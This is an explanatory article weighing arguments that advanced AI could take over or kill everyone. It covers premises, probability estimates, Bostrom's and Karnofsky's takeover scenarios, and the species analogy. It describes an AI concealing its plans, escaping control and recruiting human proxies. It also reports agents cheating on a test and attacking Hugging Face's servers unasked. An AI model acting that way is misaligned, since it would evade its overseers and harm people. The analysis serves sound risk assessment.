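# Could advanced AI kill everyone? The arguments from persuasion, physical means, nuclear weapons and human dominance over other species

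## The claim, step by step

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think that a system far more capable than any human could kill everyone on Earth. Nearly a decade before ChatGPT appeared, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end mankind (Fortune, 2026). In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Widespread public debate began only in September 2026.

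On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a long post on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the attempt to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.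 He also said that the risk from current models is low, as TechSpot noted. He was worried about what might come out of AI systems improving AI systems.

Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Some readers took it for marketing, and the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Coxon had given up his equity to leave, though, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A more useful complaint was that the warnings were vague. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quoted Coxon as saying that coming systems could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which describes their abilities but not how using them would kill everyone. The blogger Sean Goedecke phrased the question as "Okay, but how?" AIs are programs running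 in a data centre, so wouldn't someone just turn them off?

### Extinction and the outcomes near it

Superintelligence means an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Some writers define it more broadly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, describes an AI that surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". This definition includes military superiority, so such an AI would have power over humanity by definition. Sceptics want that power to be argued for, since an AI that is much better than humans at thinking might not have it.

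Extinction means the death of every human being, including submarine crews at sea and staff wintering in Antarctica. A pandemic that killed half the world would be the worst disaster in history, but it would be mass death rather than extinction, because about four billion people would survive. Civilisation could also collapse without extinction. If electricity and shipping failed everywhere for years, governments and industry might dissolve while scattered farming communities carried on. A takeover, in which AI systems gain so much control that people can no longer overrule them, might involve no deaths at all. AI systems might command the armies and run the banks while people lived in comfort but could not change what the systems did through elections or courts.

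In public argument, people use the word "doom" for any of these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* pointed out that some mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or a loss of control over society. Coxon himself called the word "kind of silly". Even careful speakers blur the outcomes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which covers more than extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, separated dying from having a bad future in *My views on “doom”* (2023), and saw a good chance of bad futures in which humanity survives. In September 2026, on joining OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expected people to lose control permanently of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Axios' *AI's extinction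 debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted that sentence alongside Hubinger's "all humans", though the two claims are very different. Christiano's describes takeover with mass death, and a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would still leave some 80 million survivors.

### Six premises

An argument that an AI could bring about extinction, in the strict sense, needs roughly the following:

1. Greater intelligence can become greater power, where power is the ability to bring about an outcome even when others oppose it.
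2. An AI can act through people, by persuading, deceiving or paying them.
3. An AI can act through machines, such as computer networks, laboratories, factories, robots and weapons.
4. Some means within its reach could kill everyone.
5. It could carry on without people, keeping its electricity, chips and equipment going with no human labour.
6. People would not stop it in time.

Arguments that AI could kill everyone often pass quickly over most of these six premises. Bensinger and colleagues argue in four steps: AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, a superintelligence would very likely behave as if it had goals, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and building such a thing would be lethally dangerous. The words "lethally dangerous" in the last step cover nearly everything in the six premises.

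Not every premise on the list has to be true for the argument to work. Acting through people and acting through machines are partly substitutes, since an AI that controls enough people can have them operate the machines, and one with enough machines may need few people. An argument for takeover alone can also drop the premises that the AI has a means of killing everyone and that it can live without human labour. A ruling AI could keep electricians and miners at work, as human rulers have. The argument still requires that intelligence can become power, that the AI has some way of acting on the world, and that people fail to stop it.

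Unlike the other premises, an AI's ability to carry on without people has little bearing on whether it could cause extinction. An AI that killed the staff of its power stations would soon stop running, but everyone would still be dead. The premise matters because an AI with further goals would have a strong reason to wait until it could manage without people.

Invented numbers can illustrate the gap between the two conclusions. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that an AI can act through people, machines or both is 96%, or 1 − (0.2 × 0.2). The chance of takeover is then 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.8, or about 61%, and the two further premises needed for extinction lower that to about 39%. Independence is unrealistic, because an AI clever enough to turn intelligence into power would probably find the remaining steps easier too, which would narrow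 the gap. Still, takeover can't be less likely than extinction that depends on it, and a person can consistently expect takeover while doubting extinction. Someone who denies that intelligence becomes power has grounds to reject both conclusions.

### Whether it could, and whether it would

None of the six premises is about what an AI would choose to do. A team at the research organisation RAND earlier took the same approach, asking only whether AI could wipe out humanity and not whether it would try. One of the team's members described the work in Scientific American.

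The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, drew a similar line when he took up the subject in October 2026. In a summary of his reasoning, Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, wrote it as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W stands for an AI having any wants at all, K for our deaths being among them, and A for its having the means to bring those deaths about. The vertical bar means "given". The first two factors make up "would". The last is "could", and the six premises are mostly an attempt to estimate it. Goedecke says an AI might kill everyone deliberately, to get them out of the way of some goal, or incidentally, as people pave over an anthill when they build a road. K as defined here misses the second case, because the road-builder doesn't want the ants dead. K therefore has to include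 wanting something whose pursuit would kill us, which is a much easier condition to meet than malice.

The usual argument is that an AI with a harmless-sounding aim could end up in conflict with people because very different aims call for similar means. An AI meant to cure a disease and one meant to make a company rich would both do better with more money and computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off halfway. A system that plans well enough to notice this has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even without any fear of death or love of power. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence. It is weaker for modest aims that are soon finished (an AI told to book a train ticket gains nothing from a second data centre), and training might outweigh it. Much therefore depends on whether developers can limit an AI's goals or give it the right ones.

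A common reply is that the extinction argument treats machines as if they were people. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, held that people imagine AI rising against humanity because they credit it with emotions and drives that machines lack. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered "nothing much". Gowers used to argue something similar. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation, never released, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the extinction argument. His main point was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and he doubted that it would have any. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, now calls his objections from that conversation "layer-1 arguments", meaning those that come to mind first and have well-established rejoinders. He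 does not claim to have a settled view of the risk itself.

The rejoinder depends on what "want" means. Gowers doesn't require felt urges. He says an AI wants something if its training has led to "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", and he puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%". His evidence is a series of incidents in 2026, especially one involving the AI company Hugging Face. By Cheung's account, in July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks by themselves) on a cybersecurity test. The test's authors estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were accidentally impossible. Training had made the agents very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat. The episode included a cyberattack on Hugging Face's infrastructure that nobody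 had asked for.

This refutes the simplest form of the reply. A chess program wins without feeling any desire to win. But the agents' behaviour fits the aim of passing a test, which is very different from an aim whose pursuit would kill everyone. In Cheung's notation, the incident bears on W but has little bearing on K. Cashmore and Boudry can still say that nothing in a machine corresponds to the hatred or ambition of a human conqueror, and they may well be right, but the argument from shared means never relied on either. It is still disputed whether training produces goals broad and lasting enough to push a system towards gaining resources and surviving.

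### What the percentages count

Estimates of the risk are called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". They vary widely, partly because people are estimating different things.

| Person | Estimate | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | three decades | Fortune |
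| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", without a definition | none given | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and founder of AMI Labs | no figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", without a definition | none given | Axios |

Amodei's 25% is higher than Hubinger's figure, but it covers outcomes in which most people live, so it doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger about extinction. The estimates also cover different periods. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, merged the two into a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, which Hubinger had not said. One person may also give different figures. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as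 suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and also as putting "the existential threat" above 50% in April 2024. "The existential threat" may include more than extinction, which would reconcile the two figures.

Surveys reduce the effect of individual quirks but don't remove the problem. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and practised forecasters about threats to humanity. Shendruk reports that, for extinction caused by AI by 2100, answers in nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%, and the highest median for any group was 4.75%. Another survey that year, by the research group AI Impacts, asked machine learning researchers two questions. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced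 AI. The second figure should be lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so wording alone seems able to double the answer.

Hinton told CNN that people who offer these figures are making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling." Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", since no one has data on AI-caused extinctions or an agreed method of calculating their likelihood. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also treats it as a number that people make up. This seems right, and it applies to low estimates as well as high ones, since no record of past cases supports either 0.1% or 20%. Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune that the risk was "not zero" and that anything beyond that was guessing. The estimates do show that some people with a close view of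 the technology take the danger seriously, but they don't establish which of the six premises is true.

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested on whether existing AI could cause humanity to lose control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, concluded that the systems of its time could not, a finding that Axios cited in September alongside the warnings. Axios explained that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Causing human extinction would require more than these abilities, which are the requirements for takeover.

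## How intelligence could turn into power

Axios listed planning, concealment and evading oversight among the abilities still missing. These are largely matters of skill, and a more intelligent system would probably be better at them. The first premise is the stronger claim that such skill could give an AI power, meaning the ability to get its way against people who oppose it. Intelligence is the ability to work out how to reach a goal, but carrying out the plan also requires the means to do so and a way past whoever resists. A chess grandmaster in prison may know how to beat the world champion but can't get to the match. Power can also come without much intelligence, as when someone inherits a throne and with it the ability to start a war.

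The computer scientist Ernest Davis used this gap to criticize *Superintelligence* (2014), the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that brought the takeover argument to a wide public. In a review excerpted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had relied on a comparison between humans and other animals, but he also named specific abilities an AI might use to gain control.

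### Bostrom's six abilities

| Ability | What an AI seeking control could use it for |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement | making itself more intelligent |
| Strategy | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | winning support, steering people's actions, escaping human control |
| Hacking | stealing computers, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
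| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on everything else |

Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed what the rest of the world's civilisation can do combined. To have a hacking superpower, an AI would have to outdo not just any single person but all the world's security services and software companies together, including any AI systems working for them.

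The AI wouldn't need all six abilities at the start. One that was very good at AI research might give itself social skills, and one that was only good at making money could hire hackers. Bostrom imagines a takeover in four stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities grow rapidly. Next it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be harmless, and escapes human control if necessary. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first so that they can't resist.

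By the last stage the AI would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. Historical examples are hard to find. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another guide in the same series, one reader suggested the United States just after 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry in 1941–42, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it. The first reader also suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that epidemics and many local allies contributed greatly to those conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions,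 with the AI advising one of them. If so, the conquistadors are a better example of how a small group with a few advantages can exploit other people's quarrels than of sheer technical superiority.

Paul Christiano was more sceptical in the same discussion. By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start stealing the world's. He did accept that a very fast jump in ability could produce a decisive advantage if it took most of the world by surprise. Another commenter objected that a project needn't outproduce everyone if it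 could control the right small part of the economy, such as the armed forces. That is true, but it assumes that the AI could take over an army, which is a large part of what needs to be shown.

### Speed, copies and coordination

An AI might also have advantages that don't depend on being cleverer than people. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) includes several in its definition of "powerful AI", which it sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, but there would also be millions of them, and each would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, a year's thinking would take less than four days.

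Copying matters at least as much as speed. Training one human engineer takes more than twenty years, whereas anyone with a trained AI can run as many copies as their computers allow. Copies of one system would also start with the same knowledge and probably similar aims, so they might avoid some of the bargaining and rivalry that slow down companies and armies. Better coordination is the least certain of these advantages, because Amodei says only that the copies could work together as humans would, and humans often have trouble coordinating.

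Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, built a whole argument on numbers in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thought that many readers would already accept Bostrom's case, but that the danger didn't depend on it. Suppose an AI is no cleverer than a capable person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes vastly more computing than running it does, so whoever has just trained one owns enough hardware to run a great many copies:

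copies = operations per second of the training cluster ÷ operations per second that one copy needs

Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. He adapted both figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a case in which the technology arrives in about 2036. If training lasts a year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the cluster performs about 3.2 × 10²² operations per second. Dividing by 10¹⁴ gives 3.2 × 10⁸, or roughly 300 million copies at once. Karnofsky instead divided the total training operations by the operations per second that one copy needs. This gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of work by one copy, which matches the first result if training lasts a year. A cluster that finished the training in three months would be four times as fast and could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.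 If each copy needed ten times as much computing as he assumed, the figure for a year's training would fall to about 30 million.

Three hundred million workers would be more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Amodei's country would do the work of 10 million people if it had a million copies running at ten times human speed, and of 300 million, as in Karnofsky's example, if it had three million running at a hundred times. Karnofsky set his example in 2036, while Amodei expected clusters large enough for millions of copies by about 2027.

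A large population isn't enough to make a group powerful, since Indonesia has around 280 million people and couldn't overpower everyone else. Karnofsky replies that the first few hundred million AI copies would be only a start. They would have the skills of highly paid scientists, programmers and traders, so they could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. People would also give AI systems much of their power, because it would be profitable to put them to work throughout the economy and perhaps in charge of robots and weapons. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks most people would worry about that, even though the attackers had no bodies on Earth.

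The comparison is persuasive about scale, but it assumes that the attackers are on the same side, as Karnofsky openly acknowledges. He uses the same assumption to answer people who expect a balance of power, in which each company's or government's AI holds the others in check. He argues that if the AIs share aims that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate, what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. Otherwise, a bank's AI might report a trading firm's AI that tried to recruit it, and the number of hostile copies could be a small fraction of 300 million.

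### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In 2022 nobody could test whether thousands of AI copies would get more done together than a few. OpenAI provided a striking case in September 2026, when it reported that a system of AI agents had answered a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, and the question was one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the agents' proof that a smooth flow can break down, even when the fluid starts at rest and the outside force acting on it is smooth.

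OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems, along with some easier ones. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

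The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about 270 each, and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Over the 88 hours, each of the 10,000 agents averaged about 40 tokens, or perhaps 30 words, a second. People speak two or three words a second. The agents' rate fits the lower end of Amodei's range, though writing quickly isn't the same as thinking quickly. The run cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is roughly hundreds of dollars per agent.

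People still did much of the managing. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, told groups which version to attack, and used a software tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The agents also had human work to build on. As Scientific American explained, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had earlier seen that the outside force, a term most experts left out, might offer a way to break the equations. The result is good evidence that thousands of copies can combine their efforts on a very hard problem, but weaker evidence that they could organise themselves for months without help, as a takeover would require.

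Moving from a proof to power over people is harder still. Nothing and nobody was working against the agents as they looked for a proof, whereas a rival army or a bank's security team would adapt to stop them. Mathematics also offers unusually quick and reliable feedback, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three researchers who study AI's effects on society, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks like this and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

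### The limit set by experiments

In most sciences, finding out whether an idea is right requires a physical experiment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents as a cheap source of ideas that people must still test slowly and at some expense. In much of science "the lab sets the pace", because cells need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish.

There are signs that AI speeds up scientists' thinking more than their testing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI. But Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses than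 before. The researchers recruited their sample through online panels, which may have drawn in too many heavy users of AI, so the exact shares could be off.

The underlying arithmetic is known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a project's time becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes this many times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman gives the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those steps 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Anthropic's study *How scientists use Claude* (2026) found that researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Even if unlimited intelligence reduced the time for everything else to zero, each researcher would finish projects only 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4).

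Anthropic's own economic model, which keeps the research budget constant, gives a somewhat higher figure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that automating all non-physical work would raise output three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, and 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics. Nobody has observed such gains, but the difference between fields suggests that the Navier–Stokes result could be a misleading guide to how fast an AI could, for example, invent a new weapon.

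Someone who thinks intelligence would bring power can reply that better thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed. Google DeepMind describes a team at Imperial College London that spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Given the problem, an AI agent returned five possible explanations within two days, and the one it ranked first was the team's unpublished answer. In another case, a Stanford researcher and the AI each chose existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Neither of his two worked in tests on human liver cells, but two of the AI's three did. Google DeepMind selected these successes to describe its own product, so they can't tell us how often such guesses are right. Still, they show that an experimenter with better ideas may need far fewer attempts, which the simple version of Amdahl's law leaves out.

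Many experiments can also run side by side, and automated laboratories could run them day and night. For now such laboratories are expensive, and James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that anything involving animals is much harder. Adding more AI agents doesn't increase the number of experiments that can run at once unless there are laboratories to run them in.

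A more important reply is that most of Bostrom's six abilities don't depend much on laboratories. A hacker learns within seconds whether an attack has worked, and a trader learns within a day whether a bet has paid off. Improving AI systems takes computing time, but it doesn't require waiting for cells to grow. Laboratory work would slow technology research the most. Strategy is hard to improve for a different reason, because an AI can't practise taking over the world and learn from its mistakes. An AI might therefore become a superb hacker and a very rich trader well before it could produce new physical technology at a similar pace. How much that delay would protect people depends on whether the AI would need new technology.

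### Permits, courts and institutions

Besides laboratory work, planning rules and public opposition could also slow an AI down. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, discusses Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a superintelligence given the task of making paperclips turns the whole planet, people included, into paperclips. Walsh says this "confuses intelligence with power". The AI would need planning permission for its factories. Even if it got permission, the public would object to so many factories, interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. He argues that the world is full of such obstacles, which keep even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else.

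Brilliant people do not generally run the world, and those who do run it often fail to get things built. This objection works well against an AI that pursues a strange project openly while people still control the courts and the police. But in Bostrom's account the AI hides its plan until nobody can resist it, and by then it no longer needs permission. Karnofsky suggests that before then it could act through human allies who bought property and rented computers in their own names, so that the authorities would see ordinary businesses. Practical obstacles would still matter, since working in secret is slow and allies may talk. They would matter much less if the AI were doing something people wanted, such as building a data centre that promised jobs and tax revenue.

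Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a broader and more careful case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as a separate species. The three now argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on gains in capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to make sure that patients are safe. They accuse both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics of wrongly assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles.

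They hold this view even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will come to automate AI research. Their criticism applies to any version of the extinction argument that defines superintelligence as all-powerful. It mostly doesn't apply to Karnofsky's version, because his AIs are no cleverer than people and have to earn, rent and recruit like anyone else.

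The reply is that changing a society and seizing control of it are different tasks. To change medicine, AI has to win over regulators, hospitals and millions of patients, most of whom can say no. A system seeking power might need only a few computer networks, some money and a small number of helpers, and it wouldn't need general consent. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the bottlenecks, for instance by making drug testing faster and more efficient. Doing so could bring real benefits, but it would probably let AI act more quickly for bad purposes as well as good ones.

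Slow institutions don't reliably favour the defenders either. Suppose a government suspected that an AI working inside hospitals, banks and power companies was hiding something. Switching it off would hurt these customers, who could go to court as Walsh's campaigners would. The evidence might be ambiguous, and the AI's owners would have a strong incentive to dispute it. Hearings and appeals would then delay the shutdown order, just as they would delay the paperclip factory.

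## The comparison with human dominance over other species

Many writers expect intelligence to bring power because of a precedent, rather than because of estimates of what AI systems could do. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people decide how much forest gorillas keep, and the usual explanation is that people are cleverer. People might end up in the gorillas' position if they build machines cleverer than themselves.

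### From Butler to the gorilla problem

The comparison is older than computers. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, traces it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which opponents of machinery warn that people will one day be to machines what "the beasts of the field" are to people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned Butler's book in a 1951 lecture. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he compared the danger to being superseded by "the pig or the rat". People don't worry about pigs, he said, because they have lived with them for so long without seeing them become much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost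 certainly come within a thousand years.

Bostrom made gorillas the standard example for this comparison. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), humans owe their dominant position to their brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Our fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

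Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans largely control what happens to other species.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. People will build machines that are much more intelligent than people.
4. Intelligence would do for those machines what it did for humans.
5. Those machines would therefore largely control what happens to people.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, concludes more cautiously that people will face the problem of keeping power forever over things more powerful than themselves. Ngo adds that the machines would have to pursue large-scale goals that conflict with ours. Even people who take the argument seriously consider it inconclusive. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls it suggestive but "far from airtight". In a later essay, Carlsmith reduced it to a single premise, that advanced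 AIs would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary."

None of these versions of the comparison ends with everyone dead. Gorillas are still alive, so it is an argument that AI could take over. Whether a dominant species drives others extinct depends on how it treats them, and humans have treated other species in very different ways.

### What people did to other species

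Nobody set out to exterminate the gorillas, but their numbers have fallen, partly because hunters kill them for meat and loggers and farmers clear their forest. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees in Western Equatorial Africa* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) estimated that about 360,000 western lowland gorillas were alive in 2013 and that the number was falling by 2.7% a year. If that rate has continued, about 250,000 are left in 2026. Ebola also killed about 5,000 gorillas in and around a single sanctuary in the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003. Wild animals carry that virus too, so not all of the decline is evidence of human power.

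Most of the harm people do to apes is a side effect of getting something else, such as timber, farmland or food. Russell imagines an AI causing harm in a similar way when someone asks it to reverse ocean acidification. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

Side effects often weaken before the last animal dies, because hunting becomes unprofitable when gorillas are scarce and some forest is too remote to be worth clearing. People can also decide to help, as rangers and vets have done for the mountain gorillas of central Africa, partly with tourists' money. The number of mountain gorillas rose from about 620 in 1989 to 1,063 in the counts of the late 2010s. This recovery is also consistent with the gorilla problem, because it depended on what people happened to value.

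The large mammals of the Ice Age show that side effects can be as severe as extinction. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning et al., 2024) counts at least 161 large mammal species that died out in the past 50,000 years. Of 57 plant-eating species that weighed a tonne or more, 11 survive. The losses follow the spread of humans more closely than they follow changes in climate, though some researchers still attribute a large share of the losses to climate.

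New Zealand is a cleaner test because the climate was fairly stable when people first settled there in about 1300. Within roughly two centuries, they had wiped out all nine species of moa, birds of which the largest weighed over 200 kilograms. Holdaway and colleagues (2014), in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa*, estimated that there was only about one person per 100 square kilometres at the time, or a few thousand people in all. The settlers hunted moa for food, took their eggs and burned the forest. Moa took years to mature and laid few eggs, so a moderate rise in deaths was enough to cause their extinction.

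Smallpox is the clearest case of deliberate eradication. The virus killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against it in 1967, and the last natural infection occurred in Somalia ten years later. Health workers looked for each new case and vaccinated the people around it until the virus stopped spreading. They could do this because smallpox had no animal host, caused an obvious rash and had a vaccine that worked well. Polio is much harder to trace because most infected people have no symptoms, and a campaign that began in 1988 still hasn't eliminated it.

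Unlike harm done as a side effect, a deliberate campaign continues after its target becomes rare, which matters greatly for extinction. Even the campaign against smallpox did not make the virus strictly extinct, because people chose to keep samples in two laboratories.

Rats and mosquitoes have done well despite centuries of effort to kill them. Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming, urbanization, and human population*, found that rat numbers had risen in 11 of 16 cities and fallen in only three. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, with about 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024 by the World Health Organization's estimate. Many mosquito populations have evolved resistance to common insecticides. Both rats and mosquitoes breed fast and use things that people leave lying about, such as food waste and standing water.

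Rats also survive partly because of human restraint. A team cleared them from all of South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic, by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters. Nobody would do that in Paris, because the bait would kill pets and possibly children. An AI that didn't care what else it killed would have no such reason to hold back.

Humans share some traits with the species that survived human dominance and others with the species that died out. Like mammoths and moa, humans breed slowly. But there are more than eight billion of them, living on every continent and eating many kinds of food, and unlike moa they could work out what was killing them and try to stop it. Habitat loss like that suffered by gorillas would probably kill people unevenly and leave some alive for a long time. Extinction would be more likely if something kept looking for the survivors, or if a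 side effect reached everywhere at once, like the loss of oxygen in Russell's example.

### Is intelligence the reason?

AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* rates the species argument as somewhat suggestive but not valid as it stands, because intelligence in animals doesn't seem to go with dominance in general. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that elephants don't rule gnats and don't obviously have more control over their environment than gnats do. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

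A defender of the comparison can answer that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, which chimpanzees and elephants never reached. Bostrom (2014) describes the human case this way in *Superintelligence*, where he says that fairly small changes in the size and organisation of the brain let our ancestors think abstractly, explain complicated ideas to one another and build up knowledge over generations. A threshold would explain why elephants don't dominate other species, but it also makes the prediction about AI less certain, because people have already crossed it. Nobody knows whether there is a second threshold, and a machine might be much better than people at reasoning and explaining without gaining a new kind of ability that people lack, as apes lack language.

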